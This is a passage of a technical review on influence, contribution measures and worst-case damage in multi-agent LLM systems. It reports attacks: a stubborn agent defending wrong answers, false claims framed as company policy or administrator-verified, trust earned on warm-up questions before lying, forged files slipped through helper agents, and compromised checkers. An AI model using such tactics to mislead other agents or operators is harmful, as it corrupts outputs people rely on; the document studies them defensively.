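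### A model of shifting opinions

In many multi-agent systems the agents debate an answer over several rounds, and their confidence shifts gradually. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to explain how people influence one another. Let *b*ᵢ(*t*) be agent *i*'s belief in round *t*, such as the probability it gives to one answer. Then

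$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i\, b_i(0) + (1-\gamma_i)\Bigl[\alpha_i\, b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Bigr]$$

The stubbornness γᵢ is the share of influence that agent *i* gives its first opinion. Of the remaining influence, a share αᵢ goes to its current opinion and the rest goes to its neighbors' opinions. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that *i* gives to *j*, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

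To find where the beliefs settle, put everything that multiplies the current beliefs into a matrix *H*, and put the stubbornness values on the diagonal of a matrix Γ. Provided repeated multiplication by *H* shrinks to zero, the final beliefs are

$$\mathbf{b}(\infty) = (I-H)^{-1}\,\Gamma\,\mathbf{b}(0)$$

Each agent's final belief is thus a weighted average of all the agents' initial beliefs. An agent's long-run weight is the average weight its initial belief has across all the agents' final beliefs, and these long-run weights add up to 1.

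When all agents have the same γ and α, the formula reduces to a form of Katz centrality. Define

$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\alpha}$$

which is the share of an agent's settled belief that comes from its neighbors. With *n* agents and the attention weights in a matrix Ω, the long-run weights are

$$\mathbf{r}^{\top} = \frac{1-\psi}{n}\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}(I-\psi\,\Omega)^{-1}$$

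This is Katz–Bonacich centrality with ψ as the decay factor. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure to score each agent's standing. The inverse matrix adds up walks of every length, as the sum for the reporting pipeline did. Centrality therefore equals influence under this model, but only if the agents are equally stubborn and the operator knows how they divide their attention.

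An attacker won't be as willing to change its mind as the others. Abedini and colleagues work out what happens when one agent never changes its belief (γ = 1) and the rest have the same ψ. If the attacker is the hub of a star, each leaf listens only to it and settles on a belief that is a share ψ the attacker's and 1 − ψ its own. Among *n* agents, the attacker's share of the average belief, counting its own, is

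$$r_{\text{hub}} = \frac{1 + (n-1)\psi}{n}$$

In the other positions, the attacker has to compete for attention. If each honest agent that hears it gives it a weight *w*, the shares are

$$r_{\text{complete}} = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{w(n-1)\psi}{n\,(1-\psi(1-w))}, \qquad r_{\text{leaf}} = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{w\psi\,(1+(n-2)\psi)}{n\,(1-\psi^2(1-w))}$$

For any team of three or more, with ψ and *w* between 0 and 1, the hub has the largest share and the leaf the smallest. Take six agents that divide their attention equally, with γ = 0.25 and α = 0.5, so that ψ = 0.6:

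| Position | Long-run weight as an ordinary agent | Share if it never changes its belief |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Any agent in a complete network | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The first column is the Katz–Bonacich score. An agent that refuses to listen to the others has a larger share at every position, and at a leaf its share more than doubles. A centrality score calculated for a cooperative team can therefore seriously understate what one compromised agent could do. If the team grows and attention stays equally divided, the attacker's share falls towards zero in a complete network or at a leaf, but at a hub it never falls below ψ.

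In the extreme case where the honest agents have no stubbornness and one agent in a connected network never changes its belief, the honest agents all end up with that agent's belief. Its position in the network affects only how long this takes.

Neither model can reproduce the damage in the reporting pipeline. R1 reaches the report only through W, so R1's influence on it equals W's influence multiplied by the attention W gives R1, which can't be more than W's own influence. But R1's actual damage is 0.5 and W's is 0.2, because C catches claims that W invents but passes errors that match a source. The models miss this difference because they give the link from W to C a single strength, whatever the message contains.

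### Attacks from the hub and the leaf

Abedini and colleagues tested their predictions on six-agent teams that debated multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. They took 100 questions from a commonsense test and 100 from a test of choosing the right software tool. They told one agent to defend a random wrong answer and rebut the others. The researchers kept only the questions that the honest agents all answered correctly when no attacker was present. They measured attack success as the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one.

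Averaged over six language models, attack success was 0.65 from the hub of a star, 0.33 in a complete network and 0.24 from a leaf. This is the predicted order, and it also held across the different models. (The rates happen to be close to the shares in the example above, but the two are not comparable, since one counts changed answers and the other averages beliefs.)

The Friedkin–Johnsen model also fitted the agents' stated beliefs well, explaining 85% to 98% of their variance, depending on the language model and the set of questions. When fitted to the first rounds and used to predict the last three, it still explained 77% to 97%. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports a similar result for groups of five identical agents, except with Mistral Large. But *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that agents from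 some model families end up with beliefs outside the range of everyone's first opinions. A weighted average can't fall outside that range, so for those models the long-run weights don't fully explain the final belief.

Xie and colleagues compared hub and leaf more directly in four-agent teams built with LangGraph and CrewAI, two common frameworks for connecting agents. They planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the instructions of either the manager or one worker. The error reached the whole system in both frameworks when it started with the manager. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. They don't state the number of runs, but the gap is wide enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

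These gaps are much larger than the difference in eigenvector centrality. In a four-agent star, the hub's score is √3, or about 1.7, times a leaf's, while the infection rates differed by factors of 10.3 and 6.3. The score describes early growth and the infection rate describes a final result, so they need not match exactly, but a likely reason for the difference is that the manager does more than relay messages. It can ignore a worker's odd claim, while the workers tend to follow its instructions. Giving every link the same β leaves out that difference in authority.

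Larger networks show a similar pattern, though the evidence is thinner. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let networks of agents grow over 100 steps, with each agent deciding how much to communicate with the others it met. They then froze the network and ran five rounds of communication on 50 questions. They report that hallucinations from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while those from peripheral agents often stayed contained. But they don't give separate rates for hallucinations that began with central and peripheral agents. Their plots instead compare networks where the prominent agents were reliable with networks where they were not.

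A capable agent can also do more good at the center of the graph. Liu and colleagues had agents choose colors so that no two neighbors matched, and mixed a few strong models with many weaker ones. Placing the strong models at the center instead of the periphery reduced the number of clashes by 1.5 with 8 agents and by 10.6 with 50.

### Equal positions, unequal influence

In a complete network every agent has the same links, so every centrality measure gives them all the same score. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) uses such a network to study what else makes an agent influential. Five agents debated questions for five rounds, and fitting the Friedkin–Johnsen model to each debate gave the agents' long-run weights.

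In most debates, a few agents dominated, and which ones did changed from question to question. The best predictor of dominance was an agent's initial confidence, especially relative to the others'. Bause and colleagues measured confidence by how strongly an agent's first belief favored one answer over the rest. A classifier using this and other features, such as competence, role and agreement with the group, was 90% accurate at predicting whether a given agent would become the most influential. With five agents, always answering "no" would be about 80% accurate. More competent agents tended to have more influence, but an agent can also be confident and wrong, and an attacker can instruct an agent to sound certain.

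The wording of a message can matter more than where it starts. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim into LangGraph teams that were solving mathematics problems. The plain claim corrupted the final result in 11.7% of runs. With the same graph, the same kind of claim corrupted the result in every run when they presented it as company policy or as verified by an administrator.

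Reputation has a similar effect. Abedini and colleagues tried a defense in which agents saw a trust score for each sender, based on the sender's answers to ten warm-up questions. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, attack success averaged 0.02 over the same three positions when the attacker gave wrong answers from the start, and 0.95 when it answered the warm-up questions correctly and lied only afterwards.

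Attack success also depends on the language model. Without the trust scores, and averaged over positions, it was 0.09 in this test for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.49 for Ministral-3-14B, a smaller model. That ratio is bigger than the one between hub and leaf. An operator who compares two systems by their graphs alone could easily rate the more vulnerable one as safer.

### Which messages agents take in

A link shows that one agent can read another's messages, but not how much notice it takes of them. Liu and colleagues therefore separate exposure from realized influence. In their model, agent *j*'s influence on agent *i* depends on *i*'s exposure to *j*, written *e*ᵢⱼ, and on *j*'s Katz–Bonacich score π*ⱼ*:

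$$c_{ij} = \frac{(e_{ij}\,\pi_j)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_k (e_{ik}\,\pi_k)^{1/\tau}}$$

The attention width τ controls how much the agent concentrates on its top sources. If two sources have products of 0.6 and 0.4, they get 60% and 40% of the influence at τ = 1. The first gets 98% at τ = 0.1 and only 53% at τ = 3.

In one test, each of 24 agents held a different clue to a problem, and the hub was confident in a wrong answer. Widening the agents' attention raised the group's accuracy by 0.64. In a 16-agent game where players vote to unmask a hidden opponent, the opponent sat at the hub, and the same change raised accuracy by 0.61. With the misleading source removed, accuracy no longer collapsed when attention was narrow.

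This is good evidence that agents in the same network can either follow their hub or correct it, but weaker evidence of how language models naturally divide their attention. Liu and colleagues set the width themselves by showing each agent only the peers that made up 90% of its calculated influence. Their formula also favors central agents by design. When they switched that part off in a simpler test, the group's error at narrow width fell from about 42 to 5.5. Operators can use the result directly, since many systems already select or summarize the messages each agent sees. The graph should include the selection rule as a weight on each link.

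### Permissions and changing routes

The graph also leaves out what each agent is allowed to do. An agent that reads messages from one colleague and pays invoices has a degree of 1, the same as an agent that only formats text. Adding nodes for outcomes, such as the published report, helps because a permission then becomes a link. But a new permission can change the scores in misleading ways. Suppose W gets permission to publish urgent reports directly. The shortest route from W to the report now bypasses C, so C's betweenness falls from 3 to 0 and C is no longer a cut vertex, even though C can still publish a lie in place of every report it handles.

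Outcome nodes don't show how bad each outcome would be. A link to a newsletter and a link to a bank account look the same unless the operator gives them different weights, and choosing those weights takes the same judgment as choosing the outcome score.

Another difficulty is that many systems choose their routes during the run, so a graph of all permitted links includes some that a particular task never uses. In AutoGen, another framework that Xie and colleagues tested, the agents share one conversation and the system picks the next speaker based on the conversation so far. LangGraph's supervisor activates only the worker it selects. A graph drawn from logs shows which links are used, but only for the kinds of runs in the logs. A compromised agent may steer the conversation towards one rarely used in honest runs.

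This may partly explain why systems with the same topology can behave so differently. In Xie and colleagues' tests, LangGraph and CrewAI are both stars, with a manager and several workers. Under the two attacks that disguised the false claim, one as policy and the other as an urgent security warning, the claim corrupted 98% to 100% of LangGraph's results, depending on the task, but only 32% to 52% of CrewAI's. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to how each framework coordinates its agents and routes messages.

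When agents choose their own contacts, their behavior shapes the graph. Zhang and Krishnamurthy assigned some agents to explain answers and others to verify them. The explainers generally became more central, even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model. An attacker who takes over a peripheral agent may therefore be able to make it central through what it says, and a centrality score computed before the attack would then be out of date.

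## Do the measures pick out the same agents?

In the reporting pipeline, the most important agent depends on the measure. W ranks first when a tester deletes agents, divides credit for the correct report by the Shapley value, or counts shortest routes. The retrievers rank first under Katz centrality, and C ranks first when the tester substitutes a lie. But a pipeline in which measures disagree is easy to invent, so studies that applied several measures to the same working system are better evidence of how often they disagree.

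Lu and colleagues made the broadest comparison. Their main teams had four to six agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and worked on four benchmarks:

- PlanCraft sets crafting tasks in a game based on Minecraft.
- WorkBench sets office tasks that involve calendars, email, customer records and other databases.
- BrowseComp-Plus asks research questions that agents answer from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents.
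- LiveCodeBench sets competitive programming problems.

The teams used the star, complete and hybrid topologies from the first section, plus an independent one in which agents never see each other's work. Lu and colleagues tried four interventions: deleting an agent, asking a language model to imagine the deletion, replacing the agent's model with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, and rewriting the agent's prompt to improve it. They scored the agents by leave-one-out and by the Shapley, Owen and Myerson values, using 100 tasks per benchmark and three runs of each team. They used another 200 tasks to test the effects of acting on the rankings.

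### Leave-one-out against the Shapley value

The Spearman correlation between two rankings is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between the leave-one-out and Shapley rankings averaged 0.82 for deletion and 0.66 for model replacement, with the other two interventions in between. Leave-one-out was also much cheaper than Shapley, at $213 versus $705 for deletion on PlanCraft and $2,205 versus $6,717 for model replacement on BrowseComp-Plus.

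Two measures can have a correlation of 0.82 even when one is seriously wrong about some agents. Deleting agents from the reporting pipeline gives leave-one-out scores of 1 for W and 0 for the rest, while the Shapley values are 2/3 for W, 1/6 for each retriever and 0 for C. The correlation between these two rankings is also 0.82. Either measure would identify the top contributor, but leave-one-out would mislead an operator who wanted to know which agents the team could do without, because it ties the retrievers with C.

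The same problem appeared on WorkBench, where two agents had the same role and tools. For deletion, the correlation fell to 0.50 in the independent teams and 0.10 in the complete network. It was 0.90 in the star, which had the same duplicate agents plus an orchestrator. When Lu and colleagues repeated the WorkBench test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead of GPT-5.4, the correlations without an orchestrator were 0.36 and 0.10, so the low agreement was not limited to one model.

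The joining orders behind the Shapley value help explain why an orchestrator raises its agreement with leave-one-out. In a six-agent team, an agent joins last in 1/6 of the orders. Only in those orders does the Shapley calculation compare the full team with the team missing that agent, as leave-one-out does. If every team without the orchestrator scores zero, an agent that joins before the orchestrator adds nothing, so only the orders in which it joins later count. It is last in 1/3 of those. Lu and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values with the essential agent always present, which lowers that share to 1/5 in a six-agent team. The correlation with leave-one-out among the other agents fell by 0.113 on average.

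The researchers also tested whether the differences in ranking mattered in practice. They altered the agents one after another in order of rank and averaged the success rate over every stage, from no agents altered to all of them. The leave-one-out order scored only 0.004 lower than the Shapley order on average, against a typical score of 0.38. This is encouraging, but the test is lenient because the first and last stages are the same whatever the ranking. In a five-agent team, those are two of the six stages in the average.

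A further 47 tests with other language models provide more direct evidence. Leave-one-out and Shapley ranked the same agent first in 39 of them. That is probably the most relevant figure for someone who can change only one agent. It doesn't show whether the same agent would do the most damage if compromised, which a later section covers.

### Removing, replacing or improving an agent

The choice of intervention mattered more than the choice of formula. In the GPT-5.4 tests, the four formulas usually gave average success rates within about 0.01 of each other for a given team and intervention. Across interventions and topologies, the averages on the same benchmark ranged from 0.26 to 0.49.

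To measure how widely influence is spread, Lu and colleagues use normalized entropy. Let *p*ᵢ be the size of agent *i*'s score, ignoring its sign, as a share of the total. Then

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The result is 1 if all *n* agents have equally large scores and 0 if one agent has everything. For the reporting pipeline's correct reports, it is 0.63 with Shapley values and 0 with leave-one-out after deletion. The Shapley values in Lu and colleagues' tests gave the following results:

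| Benchmark | Star, deletion | Star, new model | Complete, deletion | Complete, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| WorkBench | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

In the star, influence was always more concentrated under deletion than under replacement, because the team depended on having an orchestrator but not on which model filled that role. The hybrid teams showed the same pattern. In the complete network, which has no orchestrator, influence was more concentrated under deletion on two benchmarks and under replacement on the other two.

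A wide spread doesn't necessarily mean that every agent matters. The effects of replacement were small (median size 0.012), and 46% were improvements. If most of the true effects were near zero, chance variation alone would give the agents scores of similar size, and the entropy would be high. An operator should therefore check the size of the effects before interpreting their spread.

Rewriting prompts gave different results again. Deleting the coder from the programming team lowered success, measured by the Shapley value, by 0.62 in the independent topology and 0.64 in the complete network. Improving the coder's prompt, which had little room for improvement, raised it by only 0.02 to 0.03. On WorkBench, improving only the agent ranked first for prompt changes raised success by 11 percentage points, while improving only the agent ranked first for deletion raised it by 4 points.

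Even under model replacement alone, the ranking of agents depends on the substitute. When Lu and colleagues tried five substitutes on PlanCraft, the order changed, especially near the bottom. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like deleting the agent. A claim that an agent "matters" under replacement is therefore incomplete unless it names the substitute.

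### Asking a model to imagine the removal

Deleting agents requires new runs, and some teams crash without their orchestrator. It is cheaper to show a language model the transcript and ask how well the team would have done without certain agents. On PlanCraft, this cut the cost of leave-one-out from $213 to about $3. Lu and colleagues tested four judge models by comparing their estimates with the team's actual results without those agents.

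They report both the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the estimates with the order of the true values, and *R*², which compares their sizes:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{true value} - \text{estimate})^2}{\sum (\text{true value} - \text{average true value})^2}$$

An *R*² of 1 means the estimates match the true values exactly, and a negative *R*² means they are less accurate than giving the true average for every team. Suppose four teams succeed on 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of tasks, and a judge estimates 50%, 55%, 60% and 65%. The judge ranks the teams correctly, but *R*² is about −64.

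The judges made errors of this kind. In the star topology, *R*² was negative in all four tests on PlanCraft and in 14 of 16 across the benchmarks. The exceptions were two judges on BrowseComp-Plus, which scored 0.08 and 0.69. Yet the rank correlation in those PlanCraft tests was 0.67 to 0.80, not far below the 0.76 to 0.86 that Lu and colleagues report for repeating the real deletions. A judge could therefore rank the teams roughly correctly while greatly overestimating how well they would do.

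Leave-one-out subtracts one value from another, so an overestimate cancels out if it is the same for every team. In the programming teams, the overestimate varied. When agents worked independently, the judges correctly predicted that a team without its coder would solve almost nothing, and *R*² was between 0.79 and 0.96. When agents could communicate, the judges scored the teams without a coder much higher, although their true score was still zero. The judges may have assumed that the other agents could manage without the coder, even though none of them could edit the program.

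Stronger judges were not reliably better. On PlanCraft's complete network, GPT-5-mini had an *R*² of 0.78 and the larger GPT-5.4 had −10.21. Asking a judge to follow a rubric, revise its answer, or vote three times did not consistently help either. These variants overestimated the average success rate by 0.43 to 0.47 in the star and hybrid teams, where the true averages were 0.11 to 0.15.

The weakness also showed when the researchers used the rankings to choose which agent to delete. Deleting the agent that looked least useful in real deletions maintained or improved success in 12 of 16 combinations of benchmark and topology, whereas deleting the one that a judge considered least useful lowered success in 11 of 16. Imagined removal might help decide which real deletions to try first, but it is a poor basis for removing an agent.

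The methods rank similarly in a smaller test. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) compares several methods with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions, each answered by three agents. It uses the Kendall correlation, which depends on how many pairs of agents are in the same order in both rankings. The average correlation was 0.575 for leave-one-out and 0.479 for a judge model, although the judge's scores were slightly closer in size to the Shapley values. With three agents, one swapped pair lowers the correlation from 1 to 1/3, so these averages could reflect many small disagreements.

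Jiang and colleagues did better by reading one finished run in a more structured way. For each point the answer earned on a scoring rubric, a language model traces the point back through the messages. The method then finds the smallest groups of agents whose work would support that point and divides the credit with the Shapley formula. The correlation was 0.814, with an average of 14 model calls per question instead of 96. But the researchers had chosen favorable conditions, in which each agent solved a separate part of the question and did not interact with the others. One recurring error was missing a second route to the same point. In the reporting pipeline, this error would trace the published figure to R1 and give R2 no credit, although R2 had supplied the same figure.

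### CAIR against centrality

CAIR ranks agents by how much changing their output alters the final text. To build its benchmark, Giloni and colleagues used a sequence of language model calls to generate 30 workflows for everyday jobs such as suggesting gifts, planning trips and writing short stories. Ten are chains, ten have an orchestrator, and ten have a router, which reads the query and sends it down one of three branches. Each chain or orchestrator workflow has ten functions and each router workflow has three, for a total of 230.

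Since nobody knew the true ranking of the agents, Giloni and colleagues built a reference ranking from recorded runs:

1. They ran each function on 150 queries and recorded every agent's input and output.
2. They turned the difference between each agent's input and output into a list of numbers.
3. They trained a support vector machine, a standard statistical model, to predict the final output's embedding from those numbers.
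4. They applied SHAP, which uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input to a model affects its predictions, and combined the results for each agent.

The players in this Shapley calculation are inputs to the fitted model, so the calculation doesn't remove or change any agent. The table gives the share of cases in which each method chose the same top agent as the reference, or the same top two in either order.

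| Comparison | Betweenness | Eigenvector | CAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains, top agent | 29% | 48% | 35% |
| Chains, top two | 42% | 57% | 84% |
| Orchestrator, top agent | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Orchestrator, top two | 0% | 0% | 65.5% |
| Router, top agent | 0% | 0% | 93.3% |
| Router, top two | 0% | 0% | 93.3% |
| Average, top agent | 43.0% | 49.3% | 76.1% |

CAIR's large overall lead comes entirely from the router workflows. All three methods found the orchestrator every time, and eigenvector centrality did best in the chains. The averages give each type of workflow equal weight, although routers account for only 30 of the 230 functions. If every function counted equally, CAIR would score 71%, eigenvector centrality 64% and betweenness 56%. An operator with a fixed chain or a single orchestrator would gain little from CAIR if the aim were only to match the reference's first choice.

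CAIR is more useful for finding the second most important agent. In a star, every worker has the same centrality, so centrality can't identify which one matters most after the orchestrator. In the chains, CAIR correctly identified the top two agents in 84% of cases but often put them in the wrong order.

Eigenvector centrality may have succeeded in chains simply because it favors later agents. The previous section's calculation implies that it puts nearly all of its weight at the end of a one-way chain, and Giloni and colleagues report that every method, including the reference, tended to rank later agents higher. A rule that always chose the last agent might have done about as well, but the baselines did not include one.

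### The reference is another measure

Giloni and colleagues call their reference the "closest proxy for ground truth", but it has the same weakness as reading logs. It is based on which outputs occur together in ordinary runs, so it could give R2 credit even if W ignored R2's messages. The last agent in a chain has an advantage for a similar reason, since its output is the final output that the model has to predict.

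In the router workflows, each function has its own branch, so all the queries used to fit one model should take the same route. The model then has no examples of the router choosing a different branch. Any credit it gives the router must come from the wording of the router's output, even though the router's main power is to decide which agents run.

A practical test gives more reason for doubt. Giloni and colleagues added toxicity guardrails to nine workflows. Each guarded output went through 11 checks for harmful content, each a separate model call, and through rounds of rewriting if it failed. Guarding every agent made the workflows slow, so the researchers tried guarding only the top half, as ranked by CAIR or by the reference. They then measured how much the share of non-toxic final outputs changed compared with guarding everyone:

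| Workflow type | CAIR's ranking | Reference ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chains | +1.13% | −11.75% |
| Orchestrator | −13.20% | −17.71% |
| Router | −2.22% | −3.89% |
| Average | −4.76% | −11.12% |

The two rankings saved almost the same amount of time, 27.7% with CAIR and 26.5% with the reference, but CAIR's lost less than half as much protection. If the reference measured influence correctly, and guarding influential agents were the best way to stop toxic output, the reference should have worked at least as well as CAIR. At least one of those assumptions must be wrong, unless the difference is due to chance. Chance could have played some part, because there were only nine workflows and the small gain from guarding fewer agents in the chains is hard to explain any other way.

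The second assumption is questionable too. The final output determines the score, so a guardrail on the agent that writes it can catch toxic text from anywhere upstream. A ranking that happened to favor that agent would do well even if it measured influence badly. Testing the same number of guardrails on the last agents, or on random ones, would help show whether a ranking does well because it measures influence or because it favors the final agent.

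Human judgment did not settle which measure ranks agents better. CAIR and the reference ranked the agents differently in 70% of cases. Two members of the research team who had not worked directly on CAIR preferred its ranking in 58% of those cases. For router workflows, where CAIR agreed best with the reference on the top two agents, they preferred CAIR's ranking only 48% of the time. The 76.1% is therefore best read as agreement between two imperfect measures, and a measure more accurate than the reference would also fall short of 100%.

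### Where agreement comes from

Game theorists call an agent a veto player if every team without it scores zero. W is one in the reporting pipeline's contribution game. If no team scores below zero, leave-one-out and the Shapley value both have to rank a veto player first, or tied for first. Let *i* be the veto player and *j* any other agent. For leave-one-out,

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) = v(N) \ \ge\ v(N) - v(N \setminus \{j\})$$

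For the Shapley value, *i* and *j* can be compared by swapping their places in any joining order. In the earlier place, *j* adds nothing because *i* is still missing, while *i* adds zero or more. In the later place, *i* adds *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*, *j*}), where *S* is the set of other agents already present, while *j* adds that amount minus *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}). So *i* adds at least as much as *j* in either place, and its Shapley value is at least as high. The same comparison of coalitions works for the Banzhaf index.

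The formulas therefore guarantee that the measures agree on an indispensable agent. This doesn't show that the measures would agree about other agents, or that the indispensable agent is good at its job. A 2026 ICLR workshop paper whose title resembles that of Lu and colleagues' work, *Agent That Matters*, found such a case in MetaGPT, a framework that imitates a software company. On two sets of Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, the product manager was a dominant veto player, while the quality assurance engineer, who tests the code, added almost nothing or made results slightly worse. Leave-one-out was a reliable stand-in for both the Shapley and Banzhaf values. Imagined removal was again a poor substitute for real removal, and in this study it also increased token use.

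Duplicate agents make leave-one-out and the Shapley value disagree, as happened on WorkBench. An operator who knows that two agents share a role can run one extra experiment that deletes both, which shows whether the team needs at least one of them.

When routing is flexible, centrality measures mainly disagree with measures that run the system. Giloni and colleagues give a LangGraph example with a research team, a writing team, a supervisor for each, and a top-level supervisor. One query asked for search results and no document, so the writing team never ran. Both centrality measures still ranked the writing supervisor equal to the research supervisor, because the graph had not changed. CAIR ranked the top-level supervisor first, the research supervisor second, and the two research agents after them. This matched the researchers' expectations, though they tried only three queries and had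 no reference ranking for this system.

When a system has several objectives, the same method can rank its agents differently for each one. In the medical system that Lu and colleagues tested, the ranking by accuracy was nearly the reverse of the ranking by ethics. The differences in accuracy were small, however. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 0.010, or one question in the hundred tested, so the accuracy ranking might change if the test were repeated.

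The two rankings were still useful together, because they pointed to three roles (the specialist, the triage doctor and the reviewer of the doctors' reasoning) whose models seemed to hurt ethical performance while adding little to accuracy. Giving those roles a different model raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without reducing accuracy. Removing three agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points, so even with the objective settled, it was better to replace the models and keep the roles.

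## Can an agent that contributes little do great damage?

The tests in the previous section removed agents, changed their models or improved their prompts, but nobody tried to make the result worse. A ranking from such tests can badly mislead someone planning for an attack. In the reporting pipeline, the checker C adds nothing to reports that are correct, but a compromised C can replace every one of them with a false report.

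### The worst an agent could do

An attacker who controls an agent can choose among many behaviors. The agent could fall silent, make small mistakes, send a carefully chosen lie or keep working honestly. Its worst-case damage is the largest loss that any of these behaviors causes while the other agents act normally. If $B_i$ is the set of behaviors open to the attacker and a higher outcome score *Y* is better, then

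$$D_i^{\max} = \max_{b \in B_i}\bigl(E[Y \mid \text{all honest}] - E[Y \mid i \text{ does } b]\bigr)$$

A test that makes the agent act in one particular way measures one of these losses. The worst-case damage is the largest of them, so every such test gives a lower bound on it. An attacker can almost always stay silent, so the leave-one-out score from silencing an agent can't exceed its worst-case damage.

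A large ablation effect therefore proves that an agent is dangerous. An agent with a small effect may still be dangerous, because some other behavior might do far more harm than its absence. If the team does better without the agent, the lower bound on damage is negative, which is uninformative because the attacker could always cause a loss of zero by behaving honestly.

Agent C can do great damage because the system publishes every lie C tells. But when the other agents are honest, C causes no false reports whether it does its job, stays silent or passes every report unread. A tester who tried only those three behaviors could conclude that C is safe.

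The bound holds only if the test and the damage are measured with the same outcome score, and only if the attacker could produce the tested behavior. Chance can also inflate the bound. Suppose a tester runs 20 attacks 20 times each, and each attack truly causes harm in 10% of runs. The worst-looking attack then has a better-than-even chance of showing harm in at least 25% of its runs. Rerunning that attack on fresh tasks corrects the error.

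### Opposite rankings in the reporting pipeline

The pipeline handles all lies the same way, so each agent's damage from the first section is also its worst-case damage. C causes the most damage, measured by false reports, followed by the retrievers and then W. The Shapley values for contribution to correct reports rank the agents in the opposite order, so the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −1. An operator who could guard only one agent and chose the top contributor would guard W, the agent least able to get a false report published.

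The reversal arises partly because contribution here counts correct reports and damage counts false ones. If both counted correct reports, W and C would tie for the most damage and the correlation would be 0 instead of negative, so contribution still wouldn't predict damage. The pipeline is also invented, so it shows that the rankings can be opposite, not how often they are. A later section covers statistical tests of how well different measures predict damage.

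### Spare agents, checkers and final editors

Redundancy protects a pipeline better against a missing agent than against one that gives false answers. W can do without a retriever that returns nothing, but half the time it follows one that gives false answers. It needs two retrievers to tolerate one missing, and three to outvote one that gives false answers. In general, it needs *f* + 1 retrievers to tolerate *f* missing ones and 2*f* + 1 to outvote *f* that give false answers, provided that the others agree.

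These numbers apply when W is honest. When no trusted party counts the votes, a group needs more members. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) cites the classical results that a network of computers needs 2*f* + 1 members to reach agreement if *f* of them may crash, and 3*f* + 1 if *f* may behave arbitrarily.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, measured a similar gap with language models on 100 tasks. In their sequential workflow, a worker's evidence reached the final decision-maker only through a verifier. Their "flat" workflow added a direct route from the worker to the decision-maker. When the message to the verifier went missing, the direct route raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points. When the message arrived with corrupted content, the gain was only 42.3 points.

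Corrupted messages are also harder to notice than missing evidence. Among the failures with complete records, every failure caused by missing evidence gave an immediate warning sign, but 26.3% of those caused by corrupted content and 76.2% of those caused by incomplete content did not. Zhou and colleagues interfered with messages but not with the agents themselves, so these figures probably understate the problem with a compromised worker, which could send the same false information down both routes. When a fault occurred before the routes split, the extra route changed the success rate by less than 0.7 percentage points.

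Checkers are another reason for the gap, since they add little until something goes wrong. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds an Inspector to a programming team of an analyst, a coder and a tester. The Inspector reads every message between the agents and corrects any errors it finds.

| Condition | Problems solved without the Inspector | With the Inspector |
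|---|---|---|
| All agents honest | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| Coder instructed to make subtle errors | 43.3% | 74.4% |
| Errors inserted into the coder's messages | 40.9% | 67.7% |

The Inspector contributes 31.1 points when the coder's instructions are bad but only 0.2 points on honest runs. Someone who ran an ablation study only on honest runs might therefore recommend removing it.

Huang and colleagues' last condition gives a lower bound on the damage a faulty Inspector could do, although they did not test one. The Inspector handles every message, so a compromised one could insert the same errors into the coder's messages and reduce success from 76.4% to about 40.9%. An agent that contributes 0.2 points could therefore do at least 35 points of damage.

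An agent that the team doesn't need can also control the information the others receive. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, asked a strong orchestrator to answer questions from a set of files that included a forged record. When the orchestrator read the files itself in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it accepted one type of forgery in none of 180 attempts. When it left the reading to a weaker helper, the system gave the forged answer 44 times. The helper cost less to run but added nothing to accuracy, because the experiment counted only questions that the orchestrator could answer correctly alone.

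In a separate simulation, Wang and Mannby gave five models reports from a misled worker. The models repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 trials, but made no errors in 780 trials when they also received the original record. The paper's title is slightly overstated, because a strong orchestrator can filter some of a weak helper's mistakes. In one test with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the helper alone accepted the forgery 136 times out of 180, while the whole system accepted it 75 times.

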